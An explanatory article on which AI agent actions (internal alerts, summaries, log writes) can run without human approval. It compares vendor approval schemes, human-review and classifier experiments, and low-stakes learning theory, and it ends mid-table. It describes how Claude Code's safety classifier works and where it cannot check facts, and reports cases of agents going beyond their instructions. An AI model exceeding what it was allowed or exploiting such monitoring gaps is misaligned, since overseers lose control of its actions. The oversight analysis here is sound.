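# Running internal alerts, summaries and log writes without human approval

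## What internal alerts, summaries and log writes do

AI agents produce internal alerts, summaries and log writes for the people who run them. An alert asks someone inside the organisation to look at something or to act. A summary is a short text that people read in place of a longer source. A log write adds an entry to a record that people normally open only when something prompts a search. Organisations tend to let agents do all three without prior approval, because the output stays inside the organisation and someone can correct or ignore a bad one. That argument is good for one alert or log entry but weaker for a thousand that are wrong in the same way. Much of the difficulty in deciding what an agent may do alone comes from this difference.

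### Agents, tool calls and approval

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its working definition is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, similarly defines agents as software systems that contain at least one AI model and take actions within an environment. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent differs from a chatbot because it works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished the task or needs a person.

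A tool call is a single use of a tool. In Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services, a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines which inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The application around the model sends the request, and the server does the work and returns a result. A tool call can add a line to a log or post a message to the engineer on duty.

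After the model chooses a call, the application can show it to a person and wait for approval before sending the request. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications log tool use for audit. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", which is a small version of the approval tiers that larger organisations write down.

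Unsupervised operation means that a tool call runs without a person approving it first. People may still read the output later, sample it, or stop the agent halfway. Dropping approval is therefore different from dropping oversight, and some evidence suggests that people treat them differently. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share passes 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems right for programmers, who can test the output and often watch it appear. It applies less well to log writes made overnight, when people are less likely to be watching.

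In the same study, Claude rated nearly a million tool calls for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks of system health averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Watching an inbox and alerting operators to urgent business messages averaged 1.7 and 7.5. By these ratings, internal alerting is among the safest things an agent does alone. But the ratings cover single calls, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not reconstruct how those calls add up over time. The ratings therefore don't capture the harm that builds up when an agent repeatedly files urgent messages as routine.

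### What each output requires of a person

Monitoring software produced alerts and logs long before agents did, and the engineers who ran it developed terms for its output. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on keeping large computing systems running, accepts three kinds of output, which differ in what a person has to do. An alert means that someone must act immediately. A ticket means that someone must act, but waiting a few days will do no damage. A log entry requires no action, and nobody is expected to read it unless something else prompts them to.

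Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* uses "alert" for any notification meant for a human reader, including tickets, email alerts and pages (urgent messages to the engineer on duty). This broad definition is more useful for agents, because filing a ticket and waking an engineer both require someone's attention. How much attention depends on the severity of the problem. In one of the chapter's examples, a low rate of errors that lasts more than an hour might merit a ticket, while a 100% error rate is an emergency.

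People can give proper attention to only a limited number of alerts. Google wants its engineers to handle at most two events in an on-call shift of 8 to 12 hours, and it warns that people who get too many pages begin to skim or ignore them, including real ones. Alerts therefore need triage, which means deciding whether to send an alert to a person or close it. Closing an alert marks it as needing no action, and usually nobody looks at it again.

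Triage by hand is slow. One advertising team at Google looked after about 50 services and had to check every alert to find out whether users had noticed the problem. The team eventually built a shared library that decided this automatically and wrote the result to the logs and metrics at the same time. After that, false alarms fell significantly. *Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017), an extract from the same book's opening chapter, makes this a general rule that software should do the interpreting and people should be notified only when they need to act.

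An agent that triages alerts appears to fit that rule. It fits less well with another Google practice, which is to keep alerting rules simple and avoid "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds or detect causes automatically. An engineer can read a fixed rule and predict how it will handle a future error, which is much harder to do with a language model.

Google's list does not include summaries. The closest equivalent is a dashboard, a screen that shows a service's core metrics. Someone chooses those metrics in advance and they stay the same, so an engineer who uses the dashboard every day learns what it leaves out. An agent that summarizes last night's logs makes a new choice about what to include each time. The summary, like a log entry, need not require any action, but people read it instead of the logs, which they may never open, and an omission is very hard to spot from the summary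 alone.

### A failing disk, from first error to replacement

Backblaze, a cloud storage company that publishes quarterly statistics on its drives, describes what happens when a hard drive in a data centre begins to lose data. When the drive reads a sector and the data fails its integrity check, the drive tries to rebuild the data with error-correcting codes. If that fails, the drive reports an uncorrectable error and marks the sector as waiting for reallocation, and a counter goes up by one.

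A monitoring program then has to read the counter. One such program for Linux, *smartd*, checks every 30 minutes by default, according to its Debian manual page. It gives each entry it writes to the system log a level. A reading that has merely changed is logged as informational, as in the manual's example of a temperature value that moves from 94 to 93. A reading that has failed is logged as critical, and the manual warns that some of these entries mean the disk is failing and that nobody should ignore them. Both kinds of entry can go to the same file, so a disk that is getting worse may leave a run of informational entries before the first critical one.

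The program can also email a warning, but only if someone has configured it to. Without that setting, the critical entry only goes into a log file, which by Google's definition no one reads without a reason, and no one has been given a reason to read it. The disk might still appear in a morning summary if the person or program writing the summary chooses to include the entry.

After an alert goes out, someone has to decide what it means, because a drive that has stopped responding may be dying or may have a loose cable. If it is dying, a technician opens a work ticket and replaces it. Backblaze also uses these tickets to label drives as failed. The main drive in a replacement ticket counts as failed, but a drive that serves as the target of a cloning job or a temporary replacement does not.

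None of this needs an AI model. An agent becomes involved when an organisation lets it make one or more of the choices in the process, of which there are at least five.

| Point on the path | Label | If the label is wrongly lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Disk check | Changed or failed | The log holds a real fault as a routine reading |
| Alert rule | Notify or log only | The entry exists, and nobody has a reason to look for it |
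| Triage | Act or close | The fault drops out of view after someone or something had caught it |
| Summary | Mention or leave out | Readers never learn that there was a source to open |
| Work record | Failed or still in service | Statistics on that drive model come out too favourable |

Labels can also be too strict. In the third quarter of 2025, Backblaze's tables gave one 16-terabyte Toshiba model an annualised failure rate of 16.95%, compared with 1.55% for all its drives. With 5,145 drives of that model in service, this works out to roughly 220 "failures" in three months. Staff had pulled some of the drives to install a firmware update, and the counting method treats a drive as failed if it leaves the population and has not come back by the end of the quarter. Backblaze explains this in the text and says that the model is not a bad one, but somebody who saw only the table, or a one-line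 summary of it, could easily have stopped buying that drive. The people who produced the figure knew their data very well, and no AI model was involved. The error came from applying a reasonable rule to a situation it did not fit, and it was repeated for drive after drive.

### Wrong flags, and how to count them

A false positive is a harmless event that the system flags. A false negative is a real problem that the system fails to flag. The base rate is the share of all events that are real problems, and precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. People often confuse precision with overall accuracy.

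Backblaze's *What SMART Stats Tell Us About Hard Drives*, written when the company had nearly 70,000 drives, names five error counters and treats any value above zero as a reason to investigate. Lifehacker reports that 76.7% of failed drives had shown at least one value above zero, while the other 23.3% failed with no warning. Of the drives working normally, 4.2% also showed at least one value above zero. As a base rate, Backblaze (2026) reports an annual failure rate of 1.36% for 2025.

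In a fleet of 10,000 drives, about 136 fail in a year. The counters flag 104 of these and miss 32. They also flag about 414 of the 9,864 drives that survive, so only 104 of the 518 flags are correct, a precision of about 20%. The inputs come from different years, so these figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any current fleet. The test is decent, but precision is low because healthy drives outnumber failing ones by more than seventy to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

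A precision of 20% may be acceptable when a technician can check an alert in five minutes. It is more of a problem when an agent can close alerts, because an agent that closed all 518 would be right four times out of five and still discard every warning from the counters.

### Mislabelled events and mislabelled actions

All the errors so far are event misclassifications, in which an event gets the wrong label, such as "routine" for a real fault. Action misclassification is a mistake about what the agent may do on its own. It puts an action in too lenient an approval tier, so the action runs without the human approval it should have.

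Tool labels are one place where this can happen. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the standard's blog, describes how an application can use the hints attached to each tool. If a trusted server marks a tool as read-only, the application might approve its calls automatically, and if the tool is marked "destructive", the application asks the user to confirm. This works only if the marks are accurate. Under the standard, applications should treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, which guards against dishonest labels but does little when a trusted server mislabels a tool by mistake.

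The two errors do the most damage together. An organisation could reasonably group a tool that changes a ticket's status with log writes, since it edits one internal field and anyone can change the field back. But the tool can set the status to "closed", so an agent that mistakes a failing disk for a loose cable could close the ticket. If closing required approval, a person would see the diagnosis first and might catch the mistake. Without approval, the ticket closes on the wrong diagnosis, and if the agent makes the same mistake about every disk of that type (systematic misclassification), it closes all of their tickets.

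A mislabelled event is also easier to find afterwards than a mislabelled action, because once somebody pulls the disk, they can see that its condition doesn't match the diagnosis in the ticket. When an action is mislabelled, there is no false entry to find, and anyone who audits the agent's tool calls against the approval rules will find that every call was permitted.

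## How labs and companies decide which actions need approval

Several AI companies, and some organisations that use agents, publish schemes for sorting an agent's actions into approval tiers. The schemes broadly agree that an agent may search documents on its own and that a person should approve a large payment. Alerts, summaries and log writes fall somewhere between these extremes. Most schemes leave out at least two of the three, so whoever applies a scheme has to work out which tier the missing actions belong in.

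### Impact, reversibility and write access

Amazon Web Services (AWS)'s *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has the simplest scheme, which sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions are "autonomous" and run without human involvement. Medium-risk actions are "notify" actions, which go ahead while an operator is told about them, though this helps only if the notifications work. High-risk or irreversible actions are "approve" actions and wait for a person. AWS calls for a log of every oversight decision, with the reviewer's name and reasons, but it does not assign an agent's own alerts, summaries or log writes to any tier.

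By those definitions, a log entry would normally run without approval, since one entry does little damage and someone can correct it. But another page of the same guidance, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, suggests a baseline in which read-only operations run without approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external communications need stricter approval. Adding a log entry is a write, so on a literal reading a person would have to approve every entry. AWS probably wasn't thinking about log writes, but two teams could both follow its advice and end up with opposite rules for them.

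OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it reads or writes data, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automated check or send the action to a person for review. The guide's examples of high-risk actions are cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments. It lists sending emails and updating customer records as typical agent actions but doesn't rate them. Its closest example to a log write is sample code in which a search agent saves timestamped output to a database without approval, but the code is there for teaching and doesn't set a rule about which actions need approval.

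Rating whole tools is also coarse. A ticketing tool might add comments and close tickets, and one rating has to cover both actions.

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* uses an even coarser scheme that classifies entire AI systems. Systems at the lowest level serve internal informational purposes, handle low-risk data, have no external exposure and are easily reversible. They can only perform read-only actions, which Stanford lists as search, retrieve, summarize and cite. The scheme does not explicitly place alerts or log writes, but it does require human approval for updates to a "system of record", meaning a database that the organisation treats as authoritative. A maintenance record used to decide which drives are still in service would probably count as one, though a debugging log normally would not.

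Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* sets out four risk levels for agents that work on software projects. They range from documentation and formatting, which are fully automated, to production deployments, which require named reviewers and audit evidence. It doesn't mention notifications or log writes, but it allows read-only agents to inspect, summarize, classify and recommend.

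"Classify" fits awkwardly on that list. An agent that labels an alert "routine" has changed no files, so the action looks read-only. But if the label determines whether anyone reads the alert, the agent has in effect closed it. Stanford's examples for its lowest level similarly include spam filters, which determine what people don't see. The distinction between reading and writing is easy to apply and works well for protecting data, but it is a poor guide to what happens when people rely on the output.

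### Who assigns the risk label

Under Microsoft's scheme, an agent writes a plan to a file that includes a field for the plan's risk. An automated workflow reads the field and applies the plan if the value is "low". Otherwise, the plan waits for approval. Microsoft prefers a label to a written explanation of the risk because the same label always gets the same treatment.

The risk label comes with the agent's own plan, and AWS advises against relying on it. Under its security guidance, a language model should not have the final word on risk if it reads the same untrusted content that went into the request it is judging. Fixed rules should decide, and a model's opinion can be an extra input that the rules check again.

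AWS is worried about hostile content, but honest mistakes cause the same problem. An agent that mistakes a failing disk for a loose cable will probably also rate closing the ticket as low-risk, because nothing would be at stake if its diagnosis were right. It then misclassifies both the event and the action, and the check that should have caught the wrong diagnosis fails because it relies on that diagnosis.

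In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well a Claude model could label tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, comparing its labels with those of human annotators. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched the annotators 90% of the time on the main type of action, 87% on whether a tool affects other people, money or the physical world, and 78% on how sensitive the data is. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary set.

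Yan's system labels each tool when it first finds it, then stores the label. This is efficient and makes the tiers predictable, but a wrong label misclassifies every later call of that tool until someone notices.

### A reminder to a colleague and an email to a customer

Anthropic's February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls gives some idea of how agents already act without approval. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and health checks and urgent-email alerts also combined high autonomy with low risk. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

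An error in a reminder to a colleague is easier to correct than one in an email to a customer, although in both cases a tool sends text to an address and often nobody can take it back. If a reminder gives the wrong time, a second message usually fixes it. A customer who receives the wrong price may already have placed an order or shown the email to someone else, and the company may have to honour that price.

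AWS's security guidance and Stanford both require approval for external communications. OpenAI's four factors do not include the recipient, so a company that followed them literally might give its email tool the same rating for internal and external messages. A better rule would depend on the address as well as the tool. AWS similarly recommends that reviewers limit standing permissions to a specific command, resource or form of input. People seem able to write such rules themselves. In a small user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), participants wrote limits such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses".

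An address is only a rough test of whether a message is internal, though. A company mailing list may include contractors or clients, and the "participants" who got those meeting reminders may not all have worked for the same organisation.

For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not inspect the data behind Claude's ratings by hand, and it treats the study's scores as comparisons between actions rather than precise measurements. Some of the comparisons are surprising. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2 for risk, though the trades may have been simulated, while displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Displaying records is a read-only action, which most of the published schemes would allow without approval unless they also considered how sensitive the data was.

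A larger problem for alerts is that Claude rated single calls and could not see how anyone later used the output. Health checks scored close to 1 for risk, meaning little harm would follow if the action went wrong. Yet a health check that reports a faulty server as healthy can do serious harm later, when the server fails and nobody is ready. The ratings could also understate human oversight, since a customer's staff may have reviewed the output somewhere Anthropic could not observe.

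### How Claude Code sorts actions

The schemes so far are mostly advice. Claude Code has one built in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes three tiers, and none of them normally asks a person:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a check, along with actions that the user has specifically allowed.
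- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and connections to outside services, goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, uses a similar system. Its lists of permitted commands and isolated environments cover many actions, and only a small share reach the classifier.

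Under these rules, whether a log write is checked depends mainly on where the log is. The agent can normally add a line to a file in the project folder unchecked, but sending the same line to an outside logging service goes to the classifier. A summary that appears only in the conversation is not a tool call, so no tier applies to it.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Internal alerts | Summaries | Log writes |
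|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three tiers | Actions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AWS, security baseline | Operations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but read-only operations run alone | Not mentioned, but low-risk writes need one reviewer |
| OpenAI | Tools | Messages named, not rated | Not rated | Record updates named, not rated |
| Stanford | Whole systems | Not mentioned | Lowest level | Not mentioned, but updates to a system of record need approval |
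| Microsoft | Plans | Not mentioned | Read-only | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, auto mode | Tool calls | Automated check if sent through an outside service | No check in the conversation or project folder | No check in the project folder, automated check elsewhere |

Some of the classifier's default rules concern messages and records. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier blocks comments that are really commands to other software, such as an instruction to deploy. It also blocks messages that give someone sensitive details without the user's authorisation, and it blocks the agent from writing to the transcripts of its own sessions. The March post also lists disabling logging as a blocked action. The classifier allows messages between agents in the same session by default.

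These rules protect confidential information and the integrity of the record. They don't test whether an alert or log entry is true, and the classifier is badly placed to do so. When Claude Code itself sends an action for review, it includes the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls but removes the results of those calls, so that hostile text in a file cannot influence the verdict. This precaution is sensible, but it means the classifier might receive an agent's "disk healthy" message without the disk reading needed to check it.

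In March 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran commands or modified files. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onwards. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, where a person approves most actions.

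An agent that watches logs overnight usually doesn't run in an interactive session, however. From version 2.1.302, Claude Code starts non-interactive runs in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. It then denies any call that needs approval during the run, unless the organisation has arranged for it, for example with a rule that allows the call. The new default therefore leaves the organisation to decide about overnight alerts, and if nobody does, an alert may not go out.

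### The case against approving everything

AWS advises against having a person approve every action because reviewers start to rubber-stamp, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that they may miss the one call that matters among hundreds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a response to a US government consultation in which Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach human reviewers.

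Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve prompts without checking them, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans is more informative but imperfect, since users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they think it is dangerous.

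Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

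The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had stopped. The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If that pattern carried over to log writes, a person who had to approve 1,000 entries a night would stop only about 5% of the dangerous ones after the first 50 entries.

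There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general figure for human review. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the result to support a change it wanted to make. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command would not have harmed them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably favored the automated check. In the March evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

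An independent comparison by Yan found a quite different result. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action stopped about 60% of those 7, automated review stopped about 54%, and people who had written their own rules beforehand stopped about 40%. With 113 people split between three designs, the gap between 60% and 54% could easily be due to chance.

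Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because they had only 18 actions to judge, which gave them less time to get bored, and more than a third of those actions were bad. Anthropic's testers had one bad prompt in a whole session. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but if it is right, people do worst when there are many prompts and few bad ones, as there would be if they had to approve log writes.

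Neither study tested alerts, summaries or log writes. A reviewer who knows what a command does can usually see that it is dangerous, but can't tell a false log entry from a true one just by reading it. To check an entry that calls a disk reading "routine", the reviewer would have to look at the reading and repeat the agent's work. The 89% figure doesn't apply to logs either, because the automated check looked for harmful commands, not false statements. The experiments are decent evidence that approval prompts are a weak safeguard, but they don't show how much harm an agent does when it writes alerts and logs without approval.

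Approval prompts can fail because they are unclear or too frequent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in the products it surveys show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user what the command would do. In *Options, Not Clicks*, only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

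A user who clicks "Always Allow" in a moment of impatience creates a permanent rule. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead to very few real approvals, and can leave actions in too lenient a tier because someone was tired of clicking.

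A long record of approvals is the obvious evidence for an organisation to use when deciding which actions no longer need approval, but it may reflect reviewers' fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of another 115. They conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If a reviewer has approved the last 500 log writes, the entries may all have been correct, or the reviewer may have stopped reading after the first 50. Someone would have to compare a sample of the entries with the events they describe to find out which.

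## Testing whether an action is low-stakes

A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an action is safe to run without approval, so an organisation needs a better test. The usual argument for unsupervised alerts, summaries and log writes depends on the output staying inside the organisation, someone being able to correct it, readers being able to ignore it with little harm, and people noticing errors quickly.

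| Condition | Alert | Summary | Log write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output stays inside | Usually, if the address list has no outsiders | Usually, until someone forwards it | Usually, unless an outside service stores the logs |
| Someone can correct it | Yes, with a second message | Yes, until a reader acts on it | Yes, until a person or program uses the entry |
| A reader can ignore it at little cost | Yes for a false alarm, no for a missing alert | No, if people read it in place of the source | Yes on most days, no during an investigation |
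| People notice errors soon | Within minutes for a false alarm, perhaps only after the damage for a missing alert | Only if someone opens the source | Only if something prompts a search |

An error in an internal message can harm people outside the organization who never see it. If the message wrongly lists a disk holding customers' files as healthy, the customers can still lose those files.

Correcting a record doesn't undo what people did because of it. If a log lists a failing disk as "healthy", anyone with access can change the entry within seconds. But if a technician read the entry last week and left the disk in place, the correction won't recover the lost data. Being able to correct errors also helps little when they stay hidden.

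Being able to ignore an agent's output limits the harm from false positives but not from false negatives. If an agent reports that a healthy disk is failing, a technician checks it, finds nothing and loses five minutes. If the agent mistakes a failing disk for a healthy one and sends nothing, the technician has no reason to suspect that an alert is missing. The same is true when the agent leaves a fault out of a summary or logs it as a routine reading. Letting an agent raise extra alerts is therefore much less risky than letting it close them.

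Being able to ignore an alert gives people limited protection even against false alarms, because they usually can't tell that an alert is false without checking it. There would be little reason to send alerts if people could safely ignore all of them.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more exact definition in 2021. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

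Christiano wrote his definition of low stakes for research, to study how to find a good training objective without also having to deal with single catastrophic mistakes. It is still useful for internal alerts because it applies to many decisions together, whereas most approval schemes rate one action at a time.

He also put the goal in mathematical form. Over a whole deployment, the system should achieve a total utility (a measure of how well things turn out) that falls short of an aligned system's total by no more than

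O(ρk√T)

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (rho) is a limit on how much any one decision can change the outcome, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model trained on it.
- O(...) means "at most this, up to a constant factor", so the expression describes how the loss grows, not how many dollars it comes to.

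The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining, and the bound is only useful if this is small compared with everything at stake. The bound on the total loss grows with √T, which is slower than the number of decisions, T. If T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the bound on the total loss grows tenfold and the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. For the average loss to fall like this, the system has to learn from its mistakes and make fewer of them later.

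The bound ρk√T is too loose to use as a loss budget. An agent that handles 2,000 events a day and takes two days to learn from them has a k of 4,000. Its total loss cannot exceed ρT, even if every decision goes as badly as possible. With a constant factor of 1, the bound is smaller than ρT only once T passes 16 million events, which takes this agent about 22 years.

The bound also assumes that the score the system learns from matches what people want. Christiano first supposes that training can compute the true utility of each output, then acknowledges that nobody can do this, partly because some consequences take years to appear. The proof also requires convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack. He expects something similar to hold for them but can't prove it.

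Many organisations that use agents rent a model from a vendor and never retrain it. Their nearest equivalent to retraining is noticing a mistake and changing the agent's instructions. The latency then depends on how long people take to notice, which could be years.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply Christiano's definition to an AI company's internal research agent. They give a version of the bound that allows for an imperfect training signal:

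O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ (epsilon prime) is the share of cases that the system may still get wrong when training has worked as intended. The added term has no square root, so it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If an agent mislabels 1% of 2,000 events a day in a way that its training never penalises, it makes 7,300 such errors every year.

### Errors that bring no feedback

An agent can't learn from an error that nobody sees. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a mathematical version of this problem. A learner receives apples one at a time, some of them rotten, and must taste or discard each one. It can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Spam filters have the same problem, because users often don't check the spam folder.

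When an agent that triages alerts sends an event to a person, that person checks it, and the agent's operators can find out whether the agent was right. They usually get no such feedback when the agent closes an event, so they get the information they need to reduce false alarms but not missed problems.

An agent can make far more mistakes if it gets feedback only on the events it flags. Suppose exactly one of a very large number of event types is dangerous, and the agent doesn't know which. If someone reveals the right answer after every event, the agent can start by closing everything. It makes one mistake, learns which type is dangerous and flags that type from then on. If it gets feedback only on flagged events, an agent that starts by closing everything never learns which type is dangerous and keeps closing it.

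To learn anything, the agent has to flag some events that it believes are harmless. Raman and colleagues describe an older method that does this at random. In this example, it would keep the expected number of mistakes, including unnecessary flags, to at most 2√T, or 200 over 10,000 events. They also prove that no method can avoid square-root growth in the worst case. Hidden feedback therefore raises the limit in this example from one mistake to an expected 200. An agent that always closes events it believes are harmless doesn't have even that guarantee.

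Log writes can be worse. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), a paper on learning from partial feedback, classifies decision problems by how fast a learner's regret grows. Regret is the shortfall compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Depending on what the feedback reveals, worst-case regret over n decisions is zero, or it grows roughly as √n, as n^(2/3), or at least in proportion to n. For a million decisions, ignoring constants, the last three come to 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000.

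*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains these classes in terms of what the learner must give up to get the information it needs. Regret grows as √n when the learner gives up little, and as n^(2/3) when it gives up a lot, as an organisation might if it had to take disks out of service to test them. In the "hopeless" case, regret grows in proportion to n because the learner can't get the information at all, for example when two actions produce the same feedback. An agent that labels log entries "routine" or "suspicious" is in this position if nobody reads either kind, and it could repeat the same mistake indefinitely without any sign that something was wrong.

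Christiano didn't think low stakes made a system safe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. He warned that AI could still cause a great deal of trouble there, because things could get worse through many small changes that people didn't understand.

Small errors in internal records can easily build up unnoticed. Suppose an agent wrongly labels a few disk faults as routine each week. The maintenance statistics improve slightly, so a manager orders fewer spare disks and later moves a technician to another site. Both decisions are reasonable given the records, and neither gives anyone a reason to check the agent's labels.

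Buhl and colleagues address harm that builds up over many actions by asking how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome, a number they call Z. They then argue that their agent can't take that many before a correction. The same question is useful for alerts. If a company keeps two copies of every file on different disks, one missed warning may do no harm, but missed warnings about both disks that hold a file can lead to its loss.

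One proposed agent works in an isolated data centre that its operators reset after each run of, for example, 12 hours, partly so that errors can't accumulate across runs. An agent that writes logs usually has no such reset, so its entries stay in the log and it may read them on the next run as evidence of what happened.

### A rough estimate of the harm

A company that wants a dollar figure can use a much simpler calculation than Christiano's bound:

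harm = cost per error × errors a day × detection delay in days

In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 20 errors a day that cost $5 each, and nobody notices any of them for 2 days. The harm is $200, and few companies would pay a reviewer to prevent it. If the errors go unnoticed for 180 days, the harm is $18,000. If each error also costs $500 instead of $5, the harm is $1.8 million. The agent makes 20 errors a day in all three cases, so measuring its accuracy would not distinguish between them.

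Reliability engineers estimate risk in a similar way. Google Cloud recommends rating each risk by time to detect, time to repair, time between failures and impact on users. The simple estimate omits repair time, which can matter for records. After 180 days, someone has to find 3,600 wrong entries among all the correct ones.

The estimate also treats every error as equally harmful. That is reasonable for false alarms, which each waste a few minutes, but less so for missed faults. A failing disk may do no harm for weeks and then lose everything on it, and two failures together can do far more than twice the damage of one, so in these cases the estimate is too low.

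Detection delay is the hardest number to fill in, since nobody can measure it for an unnoticed error. It helps to ask what event would reveal the error. A technician's visit reveals a false alarm. A missed disk warning may come to light only when the disk fails, and a wrong log entry only when an investigator compares it with another source. If nobody can name such an event, it is safer to assume the error will last as long as the organisation relies on the record.

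Some evidence suggests that long delays are common. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 AI incidents from public sources such as court documents and regulatory filings. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, by Bajaj's definition weeks to months later. Bajaj is an independent researcher and the sample is small. Problems fixed within an hour rarely reach a court, so the share is probably lower among everyday faults.

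One of Bajaj's cases is Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office began using in 1999. Bajaj counts it as an AI failure, although it was not an AI agent. Its output was an internal record, which sounds low-stakes, but the false discrepancies it produced in branch accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Staff logged and audited the figures for years but missed the errors because they treated Horizon's output as correct.

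Bajaj also separates failures that an available check could have caught from failures that no available signal can reveal. A company can shorten the delay for the first kind by adding the check, but for the second it needs a new source of information, such as an inspection of the disk itself.

### The same accuracy, with very different harm

The harm per error depends on where the errors fall, although the estimate so far has used a fixed figure. Suppose an agent labels 2,000 events a day, 40 of them disk warnings, and is 99% accurate, so it makes 20 errors a day. If the errors are spread evenly, it mislabels 1% of the disk warnings, or an average of two every five days. If all 20 errors fall on disk warnings, it mislabels half of them, even though its overall accuracy is still 99%.

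*Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), a study of systems that inflect Japanese verbs, uses a measure called the disparity ratio, which distinguishes errors spread evenly across groups from errors concentrated in one group. The ratio is a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. For example, if disk warnings make up 2% of the events and errors are spread evenly, disk warnings account for 2% of the errors and their ratio is 1. If they account for all of the errors, their ratio is 50.

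The table adds costs of $500 for a wrongly labelled disk warning and $5 for any other error.

| | Errors spread evenly | All errors on disk warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% |
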